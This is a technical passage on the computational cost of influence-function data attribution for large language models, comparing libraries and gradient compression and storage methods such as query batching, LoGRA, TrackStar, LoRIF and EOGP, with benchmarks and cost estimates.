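Liu and colleagues also compared dattri-LLM with three other libraries: Kronfluence, which implements EK-FAC; LogIX, the software for LoGRA; and Bergson. They ran Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, each on four H200 GPUs. Every run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens from Wikipedia, with one query for models up to 32 billion parameters and four for the two largest. They tested plain dot products, EK-FAC and its simpler relative K-FAC. Each library used the largest batch that fitted in memory, and all but Kronfluence could use projection.

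On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many sequences per second as the fastest competing library in each configuration. On a model with 110 billion parameters, it processed 6.9 sequences per second for plain dot products, 5.9 for K-FAC and 5.6 for EK-FAC. No other library completed the K-FAC or EK-FAC runs at 72 or 110 billion parameters.

The average hides a clear trend for plain dot products, where running the model makes up most of the work. The advantage shrank as the models grew:

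| Model parameters | dattri-LLM, sequences per second | Fastest other library, sequences per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 177 (Kronfluence) | 3.5 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 64.4 (Kronfluence) | 2.9 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 24.6 (Bergson) | 2.0 |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 6.1 (Bergson) | 1.4 |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 (Bergson) | 1.4 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of using factors instead of full gradients, because the libraries also differ in how they compress gradients and split a model across GPUs. The K-FAC and EK-FAC times also include fitting the Hessian approximation, which takes up a large share of a run with only 512 sequences. The 3.2-fold average is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up of a long gradient pass.

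In a test with equal batch sizes on 1,024 sequences with Pythia-410M, dattri-LLM took 41 seconds to compute projected dot products for one query, and Bergson took 39. Liu and colleagues explain that a single forward and backward pass accounts for most of this time, so any library that runs the model once will take close to the same minimum time. For projected K-FAC, which involves more work besides the pass, dattri-LLM took 54 seconds and Bergson took 180.

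That minimum rises with the size of the model and the amount of data. When the model grew by a factor of 7.5, from 14 to 110 billion parameters, dattri-LLM's throughput for dot products fell by a factor of 7.2. At 6.9 sequences per second on four GPUs, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 4.7 million GPU-hours, if a speed measured over little more than a minute held for the whole run.

Better software can reduce this figure only to a limited extent. At this speed, each GPU performs roughly 390 to 590 trillion operations per second, depending on whether the backward pass includes the parameter gradients. The H200's theoretical peak at this precision is about 990 trillion. A program that reached the peak would be at most about two and a half times as fast, and the time would still grow in proportion to the number of tokens and parameters.

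### Spreading the work over more GPUs

Using more GPUs can shorten a gradient pass. In training, GPUs must combine their gradients before each update, but a gradient pass leaves the parameters unchanged. Each group of GPUs holding a copy of the model can therefore process its share of the data without communicating with the other groups. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that this makes very large runs straightforward to organise.

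One benchmark timed gradient collection on 10 million tokens of pretraining text, using 1 to 16 A100 GPUs and Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, each GPU held a complete copy. The 12-billion-parameter model was split across the GPUs of one machine, which had to exchange data during the pass. The 16-GPU run used two machines, each with its own copy of that model.

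Quirke and colleagues compared the times with an ideal in which doubling the number of GPUs halves the running time, apart from a fixed start-up period. Even in that case, the total GPU-hours do not fall. The 4.7 million GPU-hours for the 110-billion-parameter model would still take more than six months on 1,000 GPUs.

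## Can many queries share one pass over the data?

A gradient pass that takes months is hard to justify for a single query. Many queries can share the pass because the gradient of a training example depends only on the model and the example, and the query enters the score later, in the dot product. Grosse and colleagues call this query batching, and they used it to spread the computation of the training gradients over dozens of queries.

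### How a shared pass works

Koh and Liang's original procedure, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), handles one query at a time. Query batching prepares all the queries first:

1. Compute the gradient of every query, multiply each by the inverse Hessian and keep all the resulting vectors in memory.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on a batch of training sequences to get their gradients.
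3. Take the dot product of each training gradient with every query's vector and save the scores.
4. Discard the training gradients and move on to the next batch.

The output is a table with one row per query and one column per training example.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) to study which pretraining documents two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, relied on to answer questions. For each model, they scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens against 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual questions. One pass over those documents with the larger model takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations by the rule of six, so a separate pass for each of the 80 questions would have taken about 4 × 10²². The 400 million scores for one model fit in 1.6 GB at four bytes each.

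A shared pass also scores every query against the same documents, which makes the rankings comparable. Ruis and colleagues found that scores for two reasoning questions tended to correlate if the questions required the same procedure with different numbers. Scores for most pairs of factual questions did not correlate. The researchers concluded that the models draw on procedural knowledge in the documents when they reason.

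### Why memory is the limit

Scoring every pair in one pass requires keeping either all the query vectors or all the training gradients in memory. There are far fewer queries than training examples, but each query's vector is as large as a full gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each vector takes 16 GB, so a hundred queries would need 1.6 TB.

If only some of the queries fit, the program has to repeat the pass for each group, which is why Choe and colleagues' estimate for EK-FAC includes 64 passes.

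Grosse and colleagues decided against storing full gradients on disk because loading a gradient takes longer than recomputing it. A rough calculation supports this. For an 8-billion-parameter model, computing the gradient of a 512-token sequence takes about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.06 seconds at 390 trillion operations per second. To load the 16 GB gradient in the same time, a disk would have to deliver about 250 GB per second.

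### Compressing the queries

Grosse and colleagues compressed the query vectors and left the training gradients uncompressed. The compression relies on the rank of a matrix, which is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. A query's gradient for one layer is the sum of one outer product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens.

A low-rank query gradient may not stay low-rank after it is multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Suppose a query's gradient for a small layer has rows (2, 1) and (2, 1), which is a single outer product and so has rank 1. Suppose EK-FAC needs no rotation and the curvature values, including damping, have rows (1, 2) and (4, 1). Dividing entry by entry gives rows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are not multiples of each other, so the matrix now has rank 2.

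A matrix like this can still be close to one of lower rank. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into outer products ordered by strength. Here the two strengths are 2.21 and 0.79, and keeping only the stronger one gives rows of about (1.88, 0.78) and (0.78, 0.32). For a training gradient with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), the exact score is 11.5 and the compressed query gives 11.8.

Grosse and colleagues kept the 32 strongest outer products for each layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, each outer product needs 4,096 + 11,008 numbers, so rank 32 takes about 0.48 million numbers instead of 45.1 million, a 93-fold reduction. For a square layer of width 4,096, the reduction is 64-fold. If every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model had one of these two shapes, a hundred queries would take between 17 and 25 GB. Grosse and colleagues report that they could easily hold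 hundreds of compressed queries in memory.

### How much accuracy does compression lose?

Grosse and colleagues compared scores from rank-32 and full query vectors for the shutdown query on their 52-billion-parameter model. They found the scores highly correlated and described the error at rank 32 as negligible.

Ruis and colleagues measured the loss on a much smaller model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using 32 queries and 4,656 training documents. They also tested a faster, approximate SVD and splitting EK-FAC's matrices into blocks, both of which they needed for their larger models.

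| Approximations | Average correlation with uncompressed scores |
|---|---|
| SVD of the query vectors | 0.96 |
| Approximate SVD | 0.96 |
| Approximate SVD and 2 blocks | 0.95 |
| Approximate SVD and 4 blocks | 0.93 |

These correlations are computed over all the documents, so they can be high even if compression changes the order of the top few, which are usually the ones researchers read. They also measure agreement with uncompressed influence scores, not with the results of retraining.

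Low-rank compression does not suit every kind of model. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) applies query batching to image generators and reports that quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, works much better there than SVD. This is probably because the gradients of these models are not low-rank. But quantisation saves less memory, since going from 16 bits per number to 8 only halves the size.

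### When do the dot products start to matter?

Each additional query adds one dot product per training sequence. The following estimate of that cost is derived from operation counts, not measured.

As before, R is the query's inverse-Hessian-vector product for one layer, and the training gradient stays in its factors gₜ and aₜ. At rank r, R is approximately UVᵀ, where U has P rows, V has M rows and both have r columns, so the score becomes

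Σₜ gₜᵀRaₜ ≈ Σₜ (Uᵀgₜ) · (Vᵀaₜ)

For each token, the program shortens both factors to r numbers and takes the dot product of the results. This takes about 2r(M + P) operations per token, while computing the gradient takes 6MP. The ratio is

**r(M + P) / (3MP)**

For r = 32 and the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the dot product for one query takes 0.36% as much computation as the gradient. The dot products therefore take as much computation as the gradient only at about 280 queries. Neither figure depends on sequence length.

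| Queries sharing the pass | Total computation, in gradient passes | Per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 0.014 |
| 280 | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.005 |

Most of the saving in compute comes from the first hundred queries. Beyond a few hundred, the compute per query levels off near the amount needed for that query's own dot products. If the program skips the parameter gradient, the balance point comes earlier, at about 190 queries.

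Compressing queries saves memory but not necessarily computation. For a 512-token sequence, scoring a rank-32 query from the factors takes about 4.9 × 10⁸ operations. After the full training gradient has been computed, its dot product with a full query matrix takes 9.0 × 10⁷. If the full query vectors fit in memory, scoring a large batch with them would therefore take less computation than scoring it with compressed queries.

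### Normalised scores

The estimate also assumes that the inverse Hessian applies only to the queries. Some researchers divide each score by the size of the training gradient, so that examples with large gradients do not dominate the ranking. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides by a norm that depends on the EK-FAC approximation.

Computing such a norm requires a Hessian-based transformation of every training gradient. For cosine similarity, according to Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* guide, the software must multiply both the query gradient and each training gradient by the square root of the inverse Hessian before normalising them. With EK-FAC, rotating the factors of a training sequence into the eigenvector directions takes 2T(M² + P²) operations. In the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, this rotation takes about as many operations as computing the gradient, so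 normalisation roughly doubles the computation in the pass. Ruis and colleagues instead divided by the ordinary norm of the document's gradient, which needs no Hessian.

### Averaging many queries into one

When the behaviour of interest is a general tendency that appears in many outputs, the user needs only one score per training example, averaged over the queries. Because the influence score is linear in the query gradient, averaging the gradients first gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards. *HyperINF* (2024) states this as a formula for the influence of a training example on a whole validation set. The program stores only one query vector and computes one dot product per training example, however many queries are averaged.

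*Concept Influence* (2026) uses this shortcut to trace traits such as "evil" in fine-tuned models. A judge model rates the fine-tuned model's responses for the trait. The software then averages the gradients of the top-rated responses, processing one response at a time to save memory.

The average hides differences between the queries. Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) after multiplication by the inverse Hessian, so their average is (1, 0). A training example with gradient (0, 2) scores 6 on the first query and −6 on the second, but 0 on the average. An example with gradient (1, 0) scores 1 on both queries and 1 on the average, so it ranks higher even though its effect on each query is a sixth as large.

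*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) calls this cancellation "compensation" and describes a second problem, "dominance", in which a few large scores overshadow the rest. Scaling every query gradient to the same length before averaging would reduce dominance between queries, but opposite effects could still cancel. The paper proposes two alternatives. One ranks the training examples separately for each validation example, then combines the ranks. The other gives votes to the training examples at one end of each ranking. Both need a separate set of scores for each query, which an averaged query does not provide.

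Another option is to score each query separately and average the scores afterward. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) does this with query gradients compressed to rank 4, an eighth of their size at rank 32. Scoring separately takes more memory and more dot products than using a single averaged query, but it keeps the individual scores until the last step.

### Queries that arrive later

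The main weakness of query batching is that the training gradients are discarded during the pass. Chang and colleagues point out that each new query therefore requires recomputing the gradient of every training example. A researcher who thinks of 80 queries one after another needs 80 passes, even though running them as one batch would have taken little more compute than a single query.

This makes the choice of queries part of the experimental design. Ruis and colleagues, for example, tested whether their reasoning questions had correlated scores only because they looked alike. They used control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. Such controls can share the main pass if they are planned in advance.

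Saved scores can be used to answer a few later questions. Because the scores are linear, they can be subtracted as well as averaged, and the difference between two completions' scores gives the influence on the difference between their losses. This works only if both completions were in the batch.

### Software for shared passes

Bergson, the attribution library by Quirke and colleagues, has a streaming mode that computes each training gradient, scores it against a prepared set of queries and discards it. It saves only the scores, so it can handle arbitrarily large training sets with little disk space and without compressing the training gradients. According to Bergson's *Gradient Collection* page, users can score the queries individually or combine them into a mean or a sum.

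Kronfluence, the EK-FAC library, also works this way. A single call scores a set of queries against a training set and returns the full table of scores. The user can set how many queries each GPU handles at a time. Kronfluence can compress query gradients by SVD but cannot save training gradients for later use. The project still describes itself as a research repository without a stable release.

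Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model the Bergson and Kronfluence libraries could each handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. For plain dot products, the limit was 72 billion parameters for Bergson and 32 billion for Kronfluence. With EK-FAC, it was 14 billion for both, so the memory needed for the Hessian approximation can limit model size before the queries do.

A shared pass suits a user with a fixed list of queries, little disk space and a reason to avoid compressing the training gradients. If there are many queries, Quirke and colleagues suggest saving the training gradients to disk so that later queries can reuse them.

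## Can the gradients be computed once and stored?

Computing each training gradient once and saving it for later queries would remove the main weakness of query batching, which is that every new list of queries needs another gradient pass. But full gradients are far too large to store. A billion tokens of text make about 2 million sequences of 512 tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each sequence's gradient takes up 16 GB, so the full set would fill 31 petabytes. Reading a gradient back would also take longer than recomputing it.

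Choe and colleagues put a terabyte of cloud storage at about $0.03 an hour and an A100 GPU at about $4 an hour. At those rates, storing 31 petabytes of gradients would cost about $940 an hour. One gradient pass over the same text, at the speed they measured, costs about $240 in total, so storing the gradients for more than about 15 minutes would cost more than computing them again.

A practical store therefore keeps a short summary of each gradient. The summary has to work for queries that aren't known in advance, so the compression can't be designed around a particular query.

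### Random projection

The usual way to shorten a gradient is random projection. The program draws a matrix P of random numbers, with k rows and one column for each parameter, and multiplies every gradient by it. Each of the k resulting numbers is a randomly weighted sum of the gradient's entries. The program must use the same matrix for the gradients of training examples and queries.

In the two-parameter example, the query gradient is (1, 1), and the training gradients are a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1). Their dot products with the query are 2 and 1. Suppose P has a single row whose two entries are each 1 or −1, with equal probability. If the row is (1, 1), the query becomes 2, a becomes 2 and b becomes 1, so the products are 4 and 2. The row (−1, −1) gives the same products. If the two signs differ, the query becomes 0 and so do both products. Averaged over the four possible rows, the products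 equal the correct values of 2 and 1.

One row gives a very noisy estimate, so projections used in practice average over thousands of rows. With k rows, the typical error is about 1/√k of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 1.6% for k = 4,096 and 0.4% for k = 65,536. Halving the error takes four times as many rows. Two training examples can swap places in the ranking if their true scores differ by less than the error.

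The standard justification for compressing gradients with a random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For n vectors, a projection matrix whose number of rows is proportional to log(n)/ε² preserves every pairwise distance to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability. The required number of rows does not depend on the vectors' original dimension, so in principle the gradients of a larger model need no more rows.

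The influence score then uses short vectors and a small Hessian:

**influence of z on q ≈ (P∇L(q))ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L(z))**

The matrix PHPᵀ is only k × k, and a program can estimate it from the stored gradients. To score a new query, the program computes the query's gradient, projects it, multiplies it by the inverse of PHPᵀ, and takes the dot product of the result with each stored gradient.

### The projection matrix can be larger than the model

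TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, projects the gradient of the whole model at once. For a model with 8 billion parameters and k of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues calculate that the projection matrix P would take up 128 TB. Multiplying by P would also be slow. The projection takes 2k operations per parameter, while computing the gradient takes six operations per parameter per token. For a 512-token sequence, the projection would therefore take about 2.6 times as many operations as the gradient.

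TRAK's software reduces these requirements with custom GPU code and a fast transform that replaces the ordinary matrix multiplication, but it still has to compute each example's full gradient before projecting it. When Choe and colleagues tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on an 80 GB A100.

Their own method, LoGRA, avoids both the large matrix and the full gradient. It takes the two factors of each token's gradient in a linear layer, the output gradient g and the input vector a, shortens them separately with small random matrices Pₒ and Pᵢ, and multiplies them afterwards:

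projected gradient = Σₜ (Pₒgₜ)(Pᵢaₜ)ᵀ

The result is the same as forming the layer's gradient G first and then computing PₒGPᵢᵀ. For example, let a = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1), so that G has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Let Pᵢ be the row (1, 1) and Pₒ the row (1, −1). Projecting a gives 3 and projecting g gives 2, and their product is 6. Projecting G instead subtracts its second row from its first, giving (2, 4), and then adds the entries, which also gives 6.

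For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, shortening both factors to 64 numbers gives a projected gradient with 4,096 entries. The two matrices that shorten the factors hold about a million numbers in total, whereas a single matrix that projected the full gradient to the same size would hold 185 billion. Projecting the factors adds less than 1% to the operations needed for the gradient.

Choe and colleagues implement this by attaching a small extra layer to each linear layer. The extra layer's weights start at zero, so the model's output does not change, and the gradient with respect to those weights is the projected gradient. They also tried replacing the random matrices with the leading eigenvectors of the layer's inputs and output gradients. This improved accuracy on two image tasks but not on GPT-2, so they used random matrices for their large models.

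### Scoring a billion tokens with Llama 3

Choe and colleagues stored compressed gradients of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for a billion tokens of web text. The stored gradients took up 3.5 TB, or about 1.8 MB per sequence, roughly 1/9,000 the size of the full gradients. Using them, one A100 scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, which had to recompute the training gradients.

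The ratio of about 6,500 compares only scoring time and leaves out the pass that builds the store. EK-FAC would take an estimated 11,300 A100-hours for 256 queries. LoGRA would take 59 hours to build the store and less than two hours to score the queries, so the first batch would take about 1/185 of the time. The ratio of 6,500 applies only to later batches, which reuse the store.

LoGRA's scoring speed also depends on how many queries share one reading of the store. With four queries at a time, the speed fell to 1,600 pairs per second because the GPU was idle most of the time while data loaded from disk. At that speed, scoring four queries against the whole store would take about 1.4 hours, not much less than scoring 256 queries.

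Choe and colleagues stopped at a billion tokens because they ran out of disk space, not computing time. They estimated that a petabyte of storage would have let them handle more than 100 billion.

### TrackStar and a complete pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues pretrained a language model with 8 billion parameters on two epochs of C4, a collection of English web pages with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then used their method, TrackStar, to compute and store a projected gradient for every passage. The stored gradients take up 87 TB.

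TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection as LoGRA but applies it to groups of layers. It joins the gradients of every four consecutive layers, keeps the attention and multilayer perceptron parts separate, and projects each of the 16 resulting matrices to 64 by 64. It therefore stores 65,536 numbers for each passage, which is about a sixth of the space per token that Choe and colleagues used.

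The paper doesn't report GPU-hours for the pass, only that the compute required grows linearly with model size and the amount of data. At LoGRA's measured speed for a model of the same size, processing 160 billion tokens would take about 9,500 A100-hours.

Before projecting the gradients, TrackStar divides each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded. After the projection, it applies the square root of an inverse Hessian to both training and query gradients, then scales every vector to length one. This scaling takes little computation because the projected vectors are short, whereas a similar normalisation with EK-FAC can double the computation in a pass.

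On the full corpus, dot products without the scaling or the Hessian step reached a tail-patch score of only 0.04%, partly because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients filled the top ranks. Scaling raised the score to 1.95%, and adding the Hessian step raised it to 2.11%. The test used 5,415 factual statements as queries, far more than earlier studies of pretraining data had used.

TrackStar's Hessian also mixes in gradients from the queries. If every query follows the same template, this reduces the weight of directions that encode the template and gives relatively more weight to the individual fact. The projected gradients can be reused for any query, but the mixed Hessian has to change with the task.

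Chang and colleagues also varied the length of the projected gradients. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, quality had nearly levelled off at 65,536 numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was still rising, but memory limits kept them from testing longer gradients. They suspect that tracing facts needs unusually long vectors because the gradients have to distinguish many people and places.

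### Faster projections

A faster projection reduces the time needed to build the store, but only to a limited extent. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dense random matrix with a sparse one, which adds each gradient entry to, or subtracts it from, one randomly chosen slot of the short vector. For example, the gradient (5, −1, 2, 0) might become (3, −1) if the 5 is added to the first slot, the 2 is subtracted from it, and the −1 is added to the second. The work depends only on the number of non-zero entries, so using more slots takes no extra time.

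GraSS goes further by keeping only a small random subset of the gradient's entries and applying the sparse projection to those. FactGraSS, a version for linear layers, keeps a random subset of each factor's entries, multiplies the shortened factors and projects the result.

On GPT-2 small, with 4,096 numbers per layer, LoGRA reached an LDS of 0.234 and took 22 seconds to compress the gradients. FactGraSS reached 0.236 and took 6 seconds. Keeping a random subset of each factor's entries, without any projection, reached 0.239. At 256 numbers per layer, however, the random subset scored 0.103, below LoGRA's 0.119.

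Hu and colleagues then timed both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one H200 GPU.

| Method | Compression alone, tokens per second | Building the store, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 26,863 | 7,367 |
| FactGraSS | 73,811 | 8,681 |

Compression became 2.7 times as fast, but building the store became only about 18% faster. If the steps' times add up to the total, compression took about a quarter of LoGRA's time. Removing it would speed up the work by less than 40%, because the rest of the time goes into running the model and saving the results.

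### Storing each projected gradient as factors

Once gradients are stored, loading them takes most of the time needed to score queries. Li and colleagues found that LoGRA took 211 seconds to score 1,000 queries on GPT-2 small, and 96% of that time went into loading gradients. A smaller store would load faster, but shrinking it just by shortening the projections reduces accuracy.

The LoRIF method uses long projections and then compresses the result. LoGRA's projected gradient for a layer is a d₂ × d₁ matrix. LoRIF approximates this matrix by a few outer products, usually one, and saves only their factors. With one outer product, it stores d₁ + d₂ numbers instead of d₁d₂.

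For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, one LoGRA setting shortens the factors to 32 and 86 numbers and stores 2,752 numbers. A LoRIF setting shortens them to 256 and 688, which gives a projected gradient with 176,128 entries, 64 times as many, but it stores only 944 numbers, about a third of what the LoGRA setting stores.

A single outer product discards much of the gradient. For OLMo-3-7B, it captured 31% of the squared size of the projected gradients in the multilayer perceptron layers and 39% in the attention layers. For Apertus-70B, it captured 55% and 74%, respectively. Li and colleagues still found that lengthening the projection used space better than adding more outer products.

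LoRIF also handles the Hessian differently, since a matrix with 176,128 rows and columns would be too large to invert. It finds the few hundred or few thousand directions in which the stored gradients vary most and treats the curvature as constant in all others. On GPT-2 small, rank-1 storage reduced the scoring time from 211 to 11 seconds, and the simpler Hessian reduced it to 7.

### How much accuracy does compression lose?

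GPT-2 small is small enough to retrain many times, so Li and colleagues could measure accuracy by LDS. They used 233,000 training sequences and 487 queries, and retrained the model five times on each of 100 random halves of the data.

| Method | LDS | Stored gradients | Time to score 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | none | 20 h |
| LoRIF without factor storage | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB | 26 min |
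| LoRIF, 32 outer products | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 4.8 min |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 3.5 min |
| LoGRA | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, 1 outer product | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF, 1 outer product | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |
| LoGRA | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |

A large enough gradient store scores almost as well as EK-FAC. At 2,298 GiB, about a fifteenth of the size of the full gradients, the difference is within the margin of error. The score falls quickly as the store shrinks. Reducing LoGRA's store from 575 to 36 GiB more than halves its score, to about a third of EK-FAC's. LoRIF reaches a similar score to LoGRA with about a ninth of the space, but its score also falls as its store shrinks.

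Li and colleagues also checked the scores against the effects of removing single examples, in a much smaller task with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 random seeds. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

For larger models, repeated retraining was too expensive, so they used tail-patch scores.

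| Model | Method | Tail-patch score | Stored gradients | Time to score 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 13 min |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, smaller store | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger store | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 7.8 min |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 18 min |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, smaller store | 0.26% | 334 GiB | 3.7 min |
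| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger store | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 14 min |

These scores can be compared between methods but not between models, because Li and colleagues chose a different learning rate and number of examples for each model. The scores also can't be compared with TrackStar's, because Li and colleagues trained on all the retrieved examples in one step, while Chang and colleagues took a separate step for each example.

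The scores also show that LoGRA lost accuracy on the large models. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's larger store scored 1.8 times as high as LoGRA with less than half the disk space. Neither large model has an EK-FAC result, so it is unknown how much accuracy LoRIF still loses.

Li and colleagues also asked another language model to rate the top-ranked example for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical to the query). On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's examples averaged 3.0 and LoGRA's 2.5. On Apertus-70B, the averages were 2.9 and 2.2.

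### When does projection preserve influence?

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns distances between vectors, but influence scores also depend on an inverse Hessian, which projection changes. Suppose the Hessian in the two-parameter example has diagonal entries 4 and 1. The correct scores are then 0.5 for a and 1 for b. Projecting with the row (1, 1) reduces the Hessian to the single number 5, and the scores become 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 for a and 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 for b, which reverses the ranking. With the row (1, −1), both scores are 0. Averaging over the possible rows gives 0.4 for a and 0.2 for b, still in the wrong order, even though the same rows gave the correct dot products on average.

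*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) derives how long the projected gradients must be. Without damping, projection preserves all scores exactly if it keeps every direction in which the Hessian has curvature. Each projected gradient must then contain at least as many numbers as the Hessian's rank, and with fewer, no guarantee on the relative error is possible. For a large network, the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so the projected gradients would have to get longer as the dataset grows.

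Damping lowers the requirement, because it makes directions with little curvature matter less. The relevant quantity is the effective dimension,

**d = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + λ)**

where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues, or its curvatures along its eigenvectors, and λ is the damping term. A direction with curvature far above λ counts as almost 1, and one far below counts as almost 0. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and λ is 1, the rank is 5 but the effective dimension is only 2.5. Hu and colleagues prove that a length proportional to d/ε² is enough for an error of ε, measured relative to the size of the two gradients under the inverse Hessian. They also show that, in the worst case, a standard random projection cannot do with less.

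LoGRA's two-sided projection has a weaker guarantee. Each of its small matrices must be accurate on its own, so the total length of the projected vector grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Halving the error can take 16 times as many numbers, compared with four times for an ordinary projection. LoGRA's advantage is that it makes longer vectors practical.

Projection can also create false influence. Any part of a query's gradient that lies outside the directions covered by the training gradients has no effect on the true score, but after projection it can overlap with the training gradients by chance. This error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of entries in the projected gradient.

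Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The error began to fall once the projected length was comparable to the effective dimension, and lengths of 10 to 100 times that dimension were enough to approach the best possible LDS.

But a small projection error does not guarantee a useful score. More damping makes projection more accurate, but too much hides the curvature the score should account for. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the damping first, by testing it with a long projection on a small validation set, and then choosing the projection length. Their proofs cover K-FAC but not EK-FAC, and they compare projected scores with unprojected ones, not with the results of retraining.

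### Choosing directions and storing single bits

A random projection uses as much space for unimportant directions as for important ones. Heo and colleagues looked for the best summary of a given length when the queries are unknown, by minimising the average squared error for the worst possible query of limited size. The best linear summary multiplies each gradient by the square root of the inverse Hessian, then keeps the result's coordinates along the directions in which the training gradients are largest.

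Finding these directions exactly is impractical for a large model, so the EOGP method approximates them in two steps. It first uses EK-FAC to select a large set of candidate directions, up to 262,144 per layer in the largest model. It then analyses the training gradients within that set to find the best 2,048.

EOGP then stores only the sign of each coordinate and, for each layer, the coordinates' average size. Suppose a training example has the coordinates (3, −1, 0.5, −2) and a query has (1, 0, 2, −1). The exact dot product is 6. The stored signs are (+, −, +, −) and the average size is 1.625, so the estimate is 1.625 × (1 + 0 + 2 + 1) = 6.5. On OLMo 2 7B, storing one bit per coordinate gave almost the same top-20 rankings as storing 16 bits.

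On GPT-2, EOGP reached a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGRA, GraSS or LoRIF did with 1,536 KB. For OLMo 2 32B, it reduced each gradient from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB. At that size, the gradients for 15 trillion tokens, split into sequences of 512, would take about 3.4 petabytes to store.

The evidence for the larger models is less direct because Heo and colleagues measured how well each method reproduced EK-FAC's rankings. This might favour EOGP, which uses EK-FAC to choose its directions. To address this, they gave LoGRA and GraSS the same EK-FAC correction, and EOGP still did better. On GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC's top 20 also had a rank correlation of 0.95 with LDS across the methods and settings they tested.

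The matrices that convert candidate directions into final ones also take up a fixed amount of space. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they take about 1 GB for each of 448 layers and sublayers, which is more than the stored gradients take up until the dataset reaches about 4 million examples. Building the store takes about 11% less time per example than building LoGRA's.

### When does a store pay for itself?

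Storing the gradients saves computing time as soon as there is a second batch of queries. On OLMo-3-7B, building the LoGRA store took 68 hours, and each batch of 1,000 queries then took 13 minutes. Without a store, every batch would need its own pass over the training data, taking roughly as long as the build.

LoRIF often needs longer preparation than LoGRA but scores each batch faster, so the choice between their stores depends on how many batches will be scored. Li and colleagues calculate the break-even point by dividing the extra preparation time by the time saved per batch. For Apertus-70B, LoRIF's smaller store took 6 hours longer to prepare and saved 865 seconds per batch, so it broke even after 25 batches.

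| Model and LoRIF setting | Queries per batch | Preparation, LoGRA and LoRIF | Batches to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, small store | 487 | 16 and 18 min | 8.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, larger store | 1,000 | 68 and 72 h | 46.1 |
| Apertus-70B, smaller store | 1,000 | 180 and 186 h | 25.0 |
| Apertus-70B, larger store | 1,000 | 180 and 200 h | 295.0 |

The last row corresponds to 295,000 queries, more than most studies would run. A user with fewer queries might still choose that setting for its higher accuracy or smaller size. The most accurate LoRIF store for GPT-2 small takes longer than LoGRA both to prepare and to read, so its total time is longer for any number of queries.

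Disk space adds a cost that grows with time. At the prices Choe and colleagues give, their 3.5 TB store costs about $77 a month, and a new gradient pass costs about $240. If nobody uses the store for more than three months, it would be cheaper to delete it and repeat the pass. Both costs grow in proportion to the amount of text, so the limit is also about three months for a store for 15 trillion tokens, which would take up 52 petabytes.

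The Bergson library, by Quirke and colleagues, can find the top-ranked examples exactly or build an index for approximate nearest-neighbour search. The index makes queries on large stores faster because they don't have to read the whole store, but it may miss some of the best matches.

### One full pass for every checkpoint

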